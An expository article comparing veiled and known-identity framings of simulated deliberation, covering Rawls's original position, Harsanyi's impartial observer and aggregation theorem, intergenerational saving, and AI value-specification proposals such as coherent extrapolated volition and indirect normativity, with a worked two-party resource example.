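# Veil of Ignorance or Known Identities: What the Parties to a Simulated Deliberation Should Be Told About Themselves

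## Simulated deliberation and what its parties are told about themselves

A simulated deliberation models a discussion, choice or bargain among representations of several parties, and the real parties treat the result as binding or as advice. The idea comes from the social contract tradition, in which Thomas Hobbes, John Locke and others justified political arrangements by the agreement of the people living under them. The tradition lost favour after Immanuel Kant, and the American philosopher John Rawls revived it in the twentieth century. Since the early 2000s, writers on artificial intelligence have proposed related ideas to specify what a very capable AI system should aim at.

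The signatories are the real agents who agree to abide by the result, and a modelled party represents each of them in the deliberation. The designer must decide whether each party knows which signatory it represents. In a known-identity framing, the party has this knowledge and brings that signatory's values and resources with it, while a veiled framing withholds the signatory's identity. Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi both used veils, but of different kinds. The choice matters because people's circumstances affect how they argue. A party that knows it represents the owner of a village's only well will discuss water rights differently from one that might turn out to be anyone in the village.

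### Why an agreement might point to a deliberation

Most agreements state their terms, which works badly when an agreement has to last a long time or cover circumstances nobody has yet encountered. A treaty that divided land and fishing grounds in 1800 could not include a rule for radio frequencies, because its drafters had no concept of them. Even where the words still apply, the people bound by them may come to think the drafters wanted the wrong thing. An agreement can deal with both problems by instead naming a procedure for setting the terms, such as "whatever our representatives would settle on after full discussion".

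In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) argued for using simulated deliberation to set the goals of a superintelligent machine. He pointed out that moral standards change. People still living remember racial segregation on American buses, and present-day customs may look just as bad to later generations. He complained that designers who proposed to program a few moral principles into an AI never asked, "what if I got the Four Great Moral Principles wrong?" He also argued that any short list of principles would be incomplete. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives, so a machine that served only ten of them would violate the others, for instance by taking away people's liberty to keep them safe. Finally, he wanted to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the machine's starting point, as they would if its code recorded one group's conclusions.

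The drawback is that signatories do not know what they are signing. Yudkowsky wrote that if an American of 1800 had been shown the America of 2000, even most abolitionists would have recoiled at interracial marriage. Letting signatories inspect and veto the result would allow them to block improvements they fail to understand, but without that power they have no protection if the procedure goes wrong. He considered appointing a "Last Judge", a single person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no, but left open whether this safeguard would be necessary.

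A procedure still needs some fixed terms. Somebody has to write down who takes part, what they know and how they decide, and a mistake in those terms may be harder to notice than one in an ordinary clause.

### Indirect normativity

Philosophers and AI researchers use Nick Bostrom's term *indirect normativity* for defining a goal as whatever a described process of reflection would reach. *Indirect normativity*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, gives the example of defining the goal as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

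Paul Christiano (2012) tried to make the idea exact in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, an essay critical of his proposal, describes two steps. The designer makes a mathematical model of a single human brain, then specifies an environment in which that brain spends centuries reflecting on what is good. The brain comes up with a utility function, a rule that assigns a value to every outcome, and this function becomes the AI's goal. Nobody needs to be able to compute the function. The essay compares it with the number of primes below 2 to the power 2<sup>100</sup>, which has a definite value that is very hard to find.

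*Indirect decision theory*, an Arbital page from Christiano's writings on AI control, defines the utility of a possible world as how good he would judge that world to be after an idealised process of reflection. It then extends this approach to actions, so that an AI could choose the action he would rate highest after reflecting. He would not have to settle beforehand how to weigh probabilities, or even what it means for an action to cause an outcome, because the process of reflection could work on those questions too. In the meantime, the AI would have to act sensibly while uncertain what the process would conclude.

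Christiano claimed only that the 2012 proposal was, as far as he knew, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a system pursued it without restriction. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

The discussion under *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, his announcement of the proposal on the forum LessWrong, raised several difficulties, including one about what the AI could infer. The scheme depends on an AI being able to reason about the output of a process too long to run, much as people can guess that no sane reflection would end in favour of torture. A commenter asked what would happen if the AI received only a cryptographic hash of the brain data, a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. The definition would still pick out the same goal, and humans would still expect that goal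 to exclude torture, but the AI could no longer work this out from the definition, so a perfectly precise goal could give it no guidance.

Other objections concerned the person doing the reflecting. One commenter imagined being shut in a box for life to answer a moral question, and giving the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that somebody with unlimited computing power would first make the surroundings pleasant and create a community to work with, made up of copies of themselves or emulations of other people. Another participant thought this far too hard for one person to do without the values of everyone involved drifting. Christiano pointed to another source of drift. The person would soon realise that the situation was hypothetical, and he expected this discovery to change his own views about how much people in hypothetical situations matter.

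Both points carry over to agreements among several signatories. When a specification models several deliberators instead of one, it needs some account of how they settle their disagreements. What the modelled parties learn about their own situation can also change what they want, even when it has nothing to do with whose interests they represent.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, directs an AI to act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had "grown up farther together". In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, box A, from his volition, box B, which he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. CEV extends this correction to moral questions and to everyone. The AI then acts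 where the extrapolated wishes of many people agree, with more caution about causing particular outcomes than about preventing them.

The people whose wishes CEV extrapolates keep their identities and attachments, so in this respect the proposal resembles a known-identity framing. Yudkowsky's argument for including everybody, however, uses a kind of veil of ignorance, which applies to the choice of whom to include but not to the later reflection. He imagined a man named Dennis who thinks that he ought to own the world, and asked what general policy an outsider would want the programmers to adopt towards such claims. The outsider could not answer "give the world to me", because Yudkowsky would delete the outsider's name before reading the advice. He suggested that even religious extremists would then have to recommend counting all of humanity, since they could not recommend counting only themselves.

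### What a deliberation among several parties has to specify

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* describes a common form for social contract theories. Model choosers select rules in a specified setting, and their choice gives real people a reason to accept those rules if they share, or could share, the choosers' reasons. If a modelled party reasons from premises that the real person it represents would reject, that person may fairly question whether the result gives them any reason to accept the rules.

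To get a result from a simulated deliberation, a designer has to specify what the parties know, what they want and how they decide.

To tell whether a candidate rule would be an improvement, a party needs some idea of what will happen under it and what will happen if nobody agrees. Beyond that, the designer can choose whether to tell the parties their own names, values or wealth, the history of their society, or the odds of occupying each position in it.

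The parties can be given the signatories' actual wants or those of a better-informed, more rational version of the signatories. Some improvement seems harmless, since nobody gains from a representative who is wrong about which box holds a diamond. Too much can remove the problem the signatories needed to solve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of perfectly informed, perfectly rational parties who hold no religious beliefs. They would take no interest in religious freedom, so their agreement would be of little use to a society in which people of several faiths have to live together.

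How the parties reach a decision depends partly on the two earlier choices. If they all know and want the same things, one chooser can stand in for the group, because the same arguments would persuade each of them. If they differ, they need a procedure for reaching a result. They might bargain by trading concessions, or argue and accept only what survives everyone's objections. Or a rule might combine their preferences into a single ranking, which again amounts to one decision made on behalf of all.

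Getting a definite answer is in tension with getting one that belongs to the signatories. Rawls accepted that he needed restrictions on information to reach a determinate result. The philosopher Gerald Gaus objected that only an implausible degree of abstraction produces a single answer. Parties who resemble actual people, he argued, will agree at most on a range of acceptable arrangements, each better than having no arrangement, and will rank them differently. Gaus and others have also argued that a varied group may find good arrangements that a uniform one would overlook. If they are right, removing the parties' differences could cause them to miss good arrangements, even when it makes the calculation easier.

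CEV leaves much open on this point. Yudkowsky wrote that coherence was not a majority vote, and that a weak and confused preference among 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one among 10 per cent. He gave no formula for weighing preferences, and in the same essay he demoted these rules to optional additions because he worried that requiring compromise would make a bad starting procedure too hard to replace. *Time to Think about ASI Constitutions*, an essay on the EA Forum, calls the idea "notably ambiguous as to implementation" and notes that it assumes some mechanism able to turn the opinions of multitudes into a "we". Two teams implementing CEV could choose different mechanisms and so build machines with different goals.

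### Utility, the disagreement point and interpersonal comparison

Comparing the specifications requires a measure of how well each party does. A utility is a number that is higher the more strongly a party prefers an outcome. On the usual interpretation, utilities also describe attitudes to risk. If a party gives three outcomes the utilities 0, 50 and 100, it is indifferent between getting the middle one for certain and tossing a fair coin for the other two. Utility need not reflect money or self-interest, since a party may care a great deal about what happens to other people.

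The disagreement point is what each party gets if they fail to agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a simple game in which two people each write down how much they want from a pot of money. Both get what they wrote if the demands fit within the pot, and otherwise both get nothing, so the disagreement point is zero for each. Outside such games, the parties usually have something to fall back on. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), which proposes aligning AI systems with the agreements people would reach through fair deliberation, treats a contract as an arrangement that leaves each party better off, in expectation, than their best outside option. It also requires that nobody used deception, manipulation or coercion to reach the arrangement.

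An interpersonal comparison is a judgement that one party's gain is larger or smaller than another's. Utilities alone cannot support this judgement, because the zero and unit of each party's scale are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Doubling all of one person's utilities, for example, does not change the preferences they represent. Any rule that adds or averages utilities across people, or identifies who is worst off, therefore needs a common scale. Standard bargaining theory does not make such comparisons directly.

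### Two signatories and one resource

Suppose that two signatories, A and B, expect to come into a divisible resource and want a deliberation to settle how they will share it. The case and all its numbers are invented. A receives a share x, anywhere from none of the resource (x = 0) to the whole of it (x = 1), and B receives the rest, 1 − x. Their utilities are:

- for A, 100x
- for B, 40(1 − x)

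Each party's utility is proportional to its share of the resource, and a given share yields 2.5 times as much utility to A as to B. Without an agreement, A gets 40 units of utility and B gets 4. For example, a dispute could leave A with 40% of the resource and B with 10%, with the other half lost to both.

| Outcome | A's utility | B's utility | Compared with no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 40 | 4 | |
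| B takes everything (x = 0) | 0 | 40 | A loses, B gains |
| A takes four tenths (x = 0.4) | 40 | 24 | A breaks even, B gains |
| Equal shares (x = 0.5) | 50 | 20 | Both gain |
| A takes nine tenths (x = 0.9) | 90 | 4 | A gains, B breaks even |
| A takes everything (x = 1) | 100 | 0 | A gains, B loses |

Both signatories gain from any division that gives A more than four tenths and less than nine tenths. Within that range, one can get more only if the other gets less, so the wish for mutual benefit cannot determine which division they should choose.

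In a known-identity framing, the party representing A knows that it gets 40 if there is no agreement, and the party representing B knows that it gets only 4. In a veiled framing, neither party knows which of these positions is its own, and some kinds of veil also hide the two utility functions.

For now, we assume that the two scales are comparable, so that one unit of utility is the same amount of benefit whether A or B receives it. This is a strong assumption, because multiplying B's numbers by 2.5 would turn B's utility into 100(1 − x) and B's fallback into 10 without changing any of B's preferences, and A would no longer appear to get more out of each slice.

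## Rawls's original position: parties who do not know their own values

In *A Theory of Justice*, published in 1971 and later revised, Rawls (1999) asked which principles free and equal people would choose for their society if none of them knew how the choice would affect them personally. He called this imagined setting the original position. Its parties choose principles for the basic structure of society, meaning the constitution, the economic system and the other institutions that most shape people's lives. Rawls wanted the setting to be fair so that any principles the parties agreed to would be just.

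### What the thick veil hides and what it leaves

Parties behind the thick veil do not know their class, wealth, social status, intelligence or strength, or whether they are by temperament optimistic or averse to risk. They also do not know their conception of the good, Rawls's term for the aims, attachments and convictions that make up a person's idea of a worthwhile life. The veil hides the particular facts of their society too, including how rich it is, how it is governed and which generation they belong to. Without these facts, they have no basis for estimating their chances of occupying any given position.

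The parties still understand politics, economics and human psychology. Rawls put no limit on their general knowledge, because principles have to work for the people who will live under them. The parties know that resources are moderately scarce, that people make conflicting claims on them, and that nobody is strong enough to dominate everyone else. They also know that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about religion, philosophy and morality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains.

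Because the parties do not know what they value, Rawls assumed that they all want primary goods, which are useful for almost any plan of life. These include basic freedoms, access to jobs and offices and the powers that go with them, money and property, and the social conditions that help people respect themselves, such as equal standing as a citizen. Rawls conceded that some people might turn out not to want more wealth, for religious reasons, but nobody would force it on them. A party that does not know its aims therefore does better to ask for more than for less.

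According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the parties want primary goods because of three higher-order interests. Each party wants to advance its conception of the good, whatever that turns out to be, and to keep and develop the ability to form and revise such a conception. It also wants to develop a sense of justice, because other people will not cooperate with someone they cannot trust to keep fair terms.

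The parties take no interest in one another's success. Each tries to get as many primary goods as it can and does not mind if others get more. This does not make them selfish, since a party may discover when the veil lifts that it cares most about other people.

### Why Rawls hid values as well as identities

Harsanyi's thin veil hides only the parties' names and leaves everyone's values in view. Rawls thought that knowing their values would bias the parties' choice in much the same way as knowing their wealth. He gave the example of a man who would propose that taxes for welfare are unjust if he knew he was rich, and the opposite if he knew he was poor. Similarly, a party that knew it belonged to the majority religion would have a reason to propose privileges for that religion.

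Values also depend partly on the institutions that the parties are supposed to be judging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of racial prejudice that people acquire by growing up under segregation. A procedure that gave equal weight to everyone's existing preferences would include the prejudiced ones, and so preserve some of the old injustice in the new rules. Rawls wanted principles of justice to determine which aims people may pursue, so he could not derive them from the aims people already have.

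Rawls's other reason concerned freedom. People change their minds about what matters, and Rawls held that free people care more about keeping that ability than about any of their current aims. A party that does not know its current aims is not tempted to entrench them.

These reasons are weaker for an agreement between signatories whose ultimate values differ. Suppose that one organisation exists to preserve wild habitats and another to build cheap housing, and that they want a deliberation to settle how they will use land they own jointly. Their disagreement about values is the very thing they need to resolve. Representatives who did not know either organisation's purpose could protect each one's means of pursuing some purpose or other, but could not look for a plan that suited both. (Some critics go further and argue that nobody can choose principles at all without knowing their own ends,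 an objection that comes up again where AI systems do the deliberating.)

von Platz (2017), in *The Veil of Ignorance in Rawlsian Theory*, warned against moving the veil from one problem to another. Rawls designed it to find the best conception of justice for a democratic society, and designed a different veil for relations between peoples. Someone interested in justice at work or within a family would need to construct another. This agrees with Rawls's own view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* describes, that the right principle for regulating something depends on what kind of thing it is. A designer who hides the signatories' values therefore needs a reason that applies to their agreement, and cannot simply borrow Rawls's.

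### Why the parties have nothing to bargain with

In an ordinary negotiation, people know what they can offer and what they can threaten to withhold. Behind the thick veil, a party could threaten to hold out for better terms, but it would not know which terms were better for it. The parties all have the same information and the same interests, so Rawls concluded that one person picked at random could choose for everybody. He imagined a referee who would carry proposals between the parties and forbid coalitions, then pointed out that the referee would be unnecessary.

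Besides wanting a determinate result, Rawls objected to letting people profit from a strong position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this objection with Locke's social contract, whose parties know their sex, race and property. Most of them could rationally give up equal political rights for the benefits of living under a government, which would leave only propertied white men able to vote and hold office.

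The parties choose from a fixed list of conceptions of justice rather than drafting terms themselves. The list includes Rawls's own principles, several versions of utilitarianism, perfectionism (society should promote human excellence), intuitionist views (several principles should be weighed case by case), forms of egoism, and various mixtures. The parties compare the candidates in pairs until they find the one they all prefer to every other.

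Whoever writes the list therefore has a lot of influence over the result. Rawls accepted that any argument for his principles was relative to the alternatives listed, and that a different list would need a different argument. He wrote of the rest of the set-up: "We want to define the original position so that we get the desired solution." He defended this by a method he called reflective equilibrium, in which a theorist adjusts both the description of the choice and their own moral judgements until the two fit. The method needs some firm judgements to start from, and Rawls used the judgements that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. Signatories with very different values may share too few such judgements to check a setting this way.

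### The two principles and their order

Rawls argued that the parties would choose two principles, which Rawls stated in their final form roughly as follows:

1. Each person has an equal right to the most extensive total system of basic liberties compatible with the same system for everyone.
2. Social and economic inequalities must (a) give the greatest benefit to the least advantaged, consistent with fair saving for later generations, and (b) attach to positions that are open to all under fair equality of opportunity.

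Part (a) of the second principle is called the difference principle. In 1982 Rawls replaced the most extensive scheme of liberties in the first principle with a "fully adequate" one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

The principles come in strict order. A society that can secure the basic liberties may not trade any of them for economic growth, and it may restrict a liberty only to protect liberty overall. Fair opportunity comes before the difference principle, and both come before efficiency and the sum of benefits.

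The simplest argument for these principles begins with the symmetry between the parties. A party has no grounds for expecting more than an equal share of primary goods and no reason to accept less, so everyone first agrees to equality. They then notice that some inequalities could improve everybody's position, for example by paying for training or rewarding useful work. Since none of them is envious, they do not object to these inequalities. But because they start from equal shares, those who would gain least from an inequality can veto it, which leads to the difference principle.

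### The maximin argument

Rawls supported this reasoning with maximin, a rule from decision theory that selects the option whose worst possible outcome is best. A person using it would choose a society as if an enemy were going to assign them their place in it. The parties do not believe they have such an enemy, and Rawls stressed that they should not reason from false premises. He claimed only that their situation makes the same degree of caution sensible.

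Rawls agreed that maximin is usually a poor rule, and gave an example. One option pays either 0 or *n*, and the other pays either 1/*n* or 1. Maximin always selects the second option. If *n* is 1,000, the chooser gives up a chance of winning 1,000 to guarantee at least a thousandth. Harsanyi's criticism centred on this kind of irrationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the cautious option would be right for somebody who needed 1/*n* to stay alive.

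So the argument depends on what is at stake. Rawls named three features that make maximin reasonable:

- The chooser has no reliable way to estimate probabilities.
- The chooser cares very little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options could lead to results the chooser could hardly accept.

He thought the original position had all three to a high degree. The veil keeps the parties from knowing the probabilities. His two principles guarantee everyone's liberties and a decent minimum, whereas a utilitarian principle might in some conditions justify serious losses of liberty for greater total benefits. The parties also make a single, permanent choice, so a loser has no chance to recover.

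In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement*, Rawls later gave the lack of probabilities only a minor role, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This makes the argument less dependent on the thickness of the veil, since even a party that knew the odds might refuse to gamble with its freedom of religion. But the change also exposes a gap. A rival rule could guarantee the same liberties and opportunities, provide a social minimum, and then maximise average utility. Maximin gives the parties little reason to prefer the difference principle to this rule, because both prevent intolerable outcomes. Rawls used the maximin argument mainly to defend liberty and fair opportunity. He relied on other arguments for the difference principle, including the "strains of commitment", which concern whether people could keep to the agreement after learning their positions.

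### Applying the three conditions to parties with different ultimate values

An agreement among named signatories does not naturally involve ignorance of probabilities. If there are two signatories, a modelled party that has not been told which one it represents still knows there are two, and may well put its chance of representing each at one half. Rawls's parties cannot make this calculation because they do not know what positions their society contains. A designer could hide the number of signatories too, but would then have to explain why hiding a fact that everyone outside the deliberation knows improves the decision. Nobody can put reliable odds on what the resource will be worth in a century, but that uncertainty affects the signatories whether or not they know who they are.

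Whether a party cares about gains above the minimum depends on what it values. Someone who wants to protect a particular holy site has little use for resources beyond what that requires. But if they want as many people as possible to live good lives, they can always use more, and the last unit may be worth as much to them as the first. Both signatories in the two-signatory example are like this, because their utilities rise linearly with their shares. Giving up a large possible gain to raise the minimum slightly would be a sacrifice for them, so this condition fails.

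The threat of intolerable outcomes is the best support for Rawls's argument here. People with deep convictions have a lot to lose from an agreement that might give all power to someone who rejects those convictions. Rawls thought that anyone willing to gamble with freedom of conscience did not understand what sincere convictions are, and a signatory with strong ultimate values could say the same of anyone willing to risk being shut out altogether.

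This implies a guaranteed floor for everyone, but not that the parties should keep raising the lowest position once everyone is safely above that floor. Nor will a share of resources protect a party against everything it finds intolerable. If one signatory regards another's practices as an atrocity, it will find it intolerable to leave each free to use its own share. A party that does not know its values cannot raise this problem on the signatory's behalf.

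### Two answers to the numerical example

Applying maximin to A and B requires a decision about what to measure. Suppose that the parties want to make the lower of the two utilities as high as possible. Raising A's share *x* helps A and hurts B, so they should raise it only until the two utilities are equal:

100*x* = 40(1 − *x*), so 140*x* = 40 and *x* = 2/7.

A then takes two sevenths of the resource, B takes five sevenths, and each gets about 28.6 units of utility.

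Comparing people by primary goods gives a different answer. Rawls compared people by these general-purpose means, not by how much satisfaction they get from them. If the resource counts as a primary good, the smaller share is largest when both shares are equal.

| What the parties compare | A's share | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 2/7 | 28.6 | 28.6 |
| Share of the resource | 1/2 | 50 | 20 |

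Comparing utilities gives B the larger share because B gets less out of each slice. That may seem right if B is ill and needs expensive treatment to live as well as A does. It seems less fair if B has chosen to take up a costly project, since A gets less because of B's choice. Equal shares avoid this problem, but they also give B nothing extra for the illness. Two parties behind the thick veil would not know which situation they were in.

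The two measures also need different information. The 2/7 figure depends on the assumed common scale of utility. If B's numbers were ten times larger, the same method would give A four fifths of the resource. Parties behind the thick veil could not do this calculation because they do not know the utility functions, though they could agree to a rule for equalising utility and leave the calculation to someone else. Equal division avoids these difficulties, provided that both signatories want the resource for what it can do. It would be a poor measure if, for example, A could use only farmland and B only water.

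Neither calculation includes what the parties would get without an agreement. A would get 40 on its own, so the 2/7 division leaves it worse off than if it had not taken part. Equal shares benefit both parties here, but they would also leave A worse off if its fallback were 60. Rawls would have considered it a merit to ignore fallbacks, since he rejected the idea that people should get more because they can make stronger threats.

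He would also have had doubts about the example. Rawls wrote that the difference principle was not meant for dividing amounts of something among given individuals, and that it belonged to a whole system of institutions. In such a system the total can grow. Suppose letting A manage two thirds of the resource made the whole stock grow by 80 per cent. A would then hold 1.2 times the original amount and B 0.6 times, more than the half B would get from equal division. The difference principle would favour this arrangement, even though A would hold twice as much as B.

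### Parties who live at different times

The veil hides which generation the parties belong to, but Rawls lets them know that they all belong to the same one. This creates a problem when they decide how much to save for later generations. Earlier generations have already saved or failed to save, and nothing the parties do can change that. Since they care only about their own shares, they have no reason to leave anything behind.

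Suppose that A lives a century before B. If each has a representative in the deliberation, the veil protects B, because neither representative knows whether they speak for A or B. If only A's generation is represented, the veil does not protect B, and that generation can use up the resource. B's protection therefore depends more on whom the designer includes than on the veil.

Rawls's original solution was to treat the parties as heads of families who care about their nearest descendants. The philosopher Jane English and others criticised this assumption, and in the revised edition Rawls offered the alternative of requiring the parties to choose a principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed. A party that hopes to inherit something then has a reason to accept a duty to save. The resulting "just savings principle" requires each generation to save at the rate it could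 rationally expect its predecessors to have saved for it.

Rawls held that this principle requires each generation to do its fair share to establish and maintain just institutions, but that nobody may demand more of it on the grounds that its descendants would gain a great deal. He also ruled out giving less weight to later people merely because they come later. The parties might belong to any period, and each period could discount the others with equal justification, so the parties would have no reason to adopt any one period's discount rate.

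Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025), in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance*, found the requirement about earlier generations ad hoc and hard to interpret. Someone glad to be alive might want their ancestors to have followed whatever odd pattern of saving led to their birth, but it would be absurd to conclude that the pattern was just. Gustafsson and Mogensen also identified a deeper problem, which would remain even if the requirement were clear.

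### The evidential veil

Policies on saving, work and family life affect which people are born. A deliberation among everyone who will ever live therefore seems incoherent, because its members would be deciding whether some of them would exist. Gustafsson and Mogensen showed with a simple case that the difficulty remains even if the deliberation is limited to a single generation.

The first generation can either consume everything and leave no descendants, or save and bring into existence a second generation that will live much better than the first. The parties must choose a principle for this case without being told which generation is theirs, but they can work it out. The second generation will exist only if they choose to save, and their own existence cannot depend on the choice because they are already there making it, so they must be the first generation. Each wants the highest standard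 of living for itself, so they choose to save nothing and have no descendants. The requirement to follow a principle they would want earlier generations to have followed does not stop them, because there were no earlier generations.

An obvious response is to forbid principles that let the parties discover who they are. Gustafsson and Mogensen replied that the veil exists to hide facts that distinguish some people from others. If the parties choose to leave no descendants, the first generation will be the only one, so learning that they belong to it does not distinguish them from anyone else who ever lives. Treating the parties as trustees does not help, because trustees who can represent only people who exist could make the same inference about their clients.

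The solution they proposed changes what the parties believe about their own choice. The reasoning above assumes that choosing a principle causes society to adopt it. Under what they called the evidential view, the choice causes nothing, but it gives the parties evidence about which principle society follows. Suppose two sisters always vote alike. One sister's vote does not cause the other's, but she can learn how her sister votes from how she herself is voting. Under evidential decision theory, people should choose the option they would be most pleased to learn they had chosen. Under its main rival, causal decision theory, they should choose the option they expect to cause the best results.

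On the evidential view, the parties no longer have to conclude that they are the first generation. If they choose a principle of saving, this is evidence that the first generation saved, so they may belong to the richer second generation. The same reasoning explains why a self-interested party would agree to save. The parties assume that people at every time comply with the principle they choose, so choosing to save gives them the good news that their predecessors saved for them. It also becomes coherent to imagine a deliberation among everyone who ever lives, because the choice no longer affects who exists.

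A designer who adopts this solution has to give the modelled parties a contested theory of rational choice, one that the signatories may not accept. Parties who followed causal decision theory would not care which principle they picked, since on the evidential view their choice has no effects. The good news also depends on the assumption of full compliance. Real signatories who agree to save learn very little about whether their grandparents saved, and they can usually find that out directly.

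Gustafsson and Mogensen then asked which principle the parties would choose, assuming that they maximise expected utility rather than follow maximin. Rawls had not applied maximin to saving either. He thought it would require no saving at all, because the first generation is the worst off and saving cannot help it. Gustafsson and Mogensen found that the parties' choice depends on how they treat people who may never exist.

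In one of their cases, the first generation gets 5 if it does not save and 1 if it does. If it saves, there is an even chance that a second generation of the same size will exist and get 13. The value of saving could be any of the following:

| How a party reasons | Value of saving | Compared with 5 for not saving |
|---|---|---|
| It takes each generation's expected welfare, given that the generation exists, and averages the two | (1 + 13)/2 = 7 | Better |
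| It treats all three possible positions as equally likely | (1 + 13 + 1)/3 = 5 | Equal |
| It averages welfare within each possible outcome, then weights the outcomes by their chances | (7 + 1)/2 = 4 | Worse |

They rejected the first two methods because each can lead to a bad plan when choices come in sequence. For instance, a party using the first method may foresee that it would later prefer to create a second generation. To avoid reaching that stage, it takes an early exit that gives the first generation 2 or 10, depending on chance. If it had carried on and then declined to create anyone, the first generation would have got 3 or 11. Either way, the exit leaves the only people who exist worse off. Treating all the possible positions as equally likely can produce the same kind of mistake.

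The third method avoids this problem. Under the resulting principle, society should maximise the expected average welfare of the people who exist. Oddly, this principle can favour an option that gives each generation lower expected welfare, given that the generation exists. Gustafsson and Mogensen argued that the parties need not mind, because their choice also changes how likely they are to belong to each generation.

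A veil built to solve Rawls's problem of saving thus leads to a form of average utilitarianism, the main rival he hoped to defeat. Several objections to average utilitarianism appeal to moral intuitions, so parties who care only about their own ends would ignore these objections. Gustafsson and Mogensen allowed that the objections might still count against the whole method of deriving justice from a choice behind a veil.

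## Harsanyi's impartial observer: an equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi used his own version of the veil of ignorance to reach average utilitarianism, several years before Rawls published anything about the original position. In 1953 he asked which society a rational person would prefer if they had an equal chance of being any of its members, and concluded that they would prefer the one with the highest average utility. The economist William Vickrey had published a related argument in 1945, but Harsanyi said he had worked independently, as Daskal notes in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity* (2015).

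Economists call this imagined chooser the impartial observer. The thin veil hides only which person the observer will be. The observer knows how many people there are, what each will have under each option, and what each wants. In the two-signatory example, the observer knows both utility functions and has an even chance of being A or B, which is enough to calculate an exact answer.

### From choosing a life to averaging utilities

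Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives a precise version of the argument, which has four steps.

1. The observer compares pairs, each made up of an outcome and an identity. One pair might be "there is a drought and I am the farmer", and another "there is a drought and I am the innkeeper". The observer also compares gambles over such pairs.
2. The observer's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory. Roughly, the observer can rank any two gambles consistently, a small enough change in the odds never reverses a clear preference, and a preference between two gambles survives when the observer mixes both with the same third gamble in the same proportion. Anyone who satisfies these axioms acts as if they gave each pair a number and chose the gamble with the highest probability-weighted average.
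3. When a choice concerns only what will happen to them as person *i*, the observer adopts person *i*'s own preferences. If the innkeeper would rather have a small steady income than gamble on a good season, then so would an observer who was certain to be the innkeeper. Greaves calls this the principle of acceptance.
4. The observer has the same chance, 1/*n*, of being each of the *n* people.

Let u<sub>i</sub>(X) be the number that the observer gives to being person *i* under outcome X. Because of the third step, these numbers also represent person *i*'s own preferences among gambles. Averaging over the equal chances gives the value of the outcome as a whole:

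W(X) = (1/n) × [u<sub>1</sub>(X) + u<sub>2</sub>(X) + … + u<sub>n</sub>(X)]

The observer therefore ranks societies by average utility. The population is fixed in this argument, so ranking by total utility would give the same order.

The formula needs a common scale, and people's own preferences do not provide one. The observer must judge whether a bad year for the farmer is worse than a bad year for the innkeeper. Two observers could agree about everything the farmer and the innkeeper want and still disagree about which of them it would be better to be.

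*Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (Weithman, 2025) reports that in a later statement of the theory, Harsanyi had each party suppose that it might end up in another person's position with that person's utility function. The party must then picture each life complete with the aims of the person living it, which was one of the things Rawls objected to. Comparing a farmer's life with an innkeeper's is hard even though both want to eat and be healthy, and it is harder when the signatories' ultimate values differ. An observer might have to decide, with no aims of their own to use as a standard, whether it is better to be someone devoted to wild habitats who gets half the land or someone devoted to cheap housing who gets the other half.

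### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, also argued for adding up utilities without asking anyone to imagine being somebody else. The resulting theorem, now known as the aggregation theorem, makes three assumptions:

- Each individual's ranking of gambles obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The group's overall ranking of gambles obeys them too.
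- If every individual finds one gamble at least as good as another, the group ranks it at least as high. If, in addition, at least one individual finds it strictly better, the group ranks it strictly higher.

Economists call the last assumption the Pareto condition. Harsanyi proved that the overall ranking must then follow a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, a<sub>1</sub>u<sub>1</sub> + … + a<sub>n</sub>u<sub>n</sub>, with positive weights.

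If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, the Pareto condition makes the group indifferent too, so the group's valuation can depend only on the individuals' expected utilities. If a fair coin decides which of two gambles is played, each person's expected utility is halfway between its values for the two gambles. The group's valuation is also halfway between its two values, because the group follows expected utility theory too. The same reasoning applies to mixtures with any other odds. Only a weighted sum of the individuals' expected utilities, perhaps with a constant added, meets these conditions.

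Parties could accept all three assumptions without a veil, knowing exactly who they are, but the theorem doesn't fix the weights, which determine who gets the resource in the two-signatory example. The parties would have to maximise *a* × 100*x* + *b* × 40(1 − *x*), where *a* is A's weight and *b* is B's. A takes the whole resource if *b* is less than 2.5 times *a*, and B takes it if *b* is more than 2.5 times *a*. Parties who know their identities will each want more weight for themselves, so they need something else, such as the bargaining rules in the next section, to set the weights. In the 1955 paper, Harsanyi held that the weights could have an objective basis if enough facts about the individuals were available, and otherwise depended on subjective value judgements. Other economists have since derived equal weights by adding an anonymity condition, under which it makes no difference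 who occupies which position, but this helps only once everybody's utilities are on a common scale.

Some critics reject the assumptions themselves. In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected to the requirement that the group follow expected utility theory. Suppose that A and B would benefit equally from something indivisible. A group that follows the theory is indifferent between giving it to A and tossing a coin for it, although many people would think the coin toss fairer.

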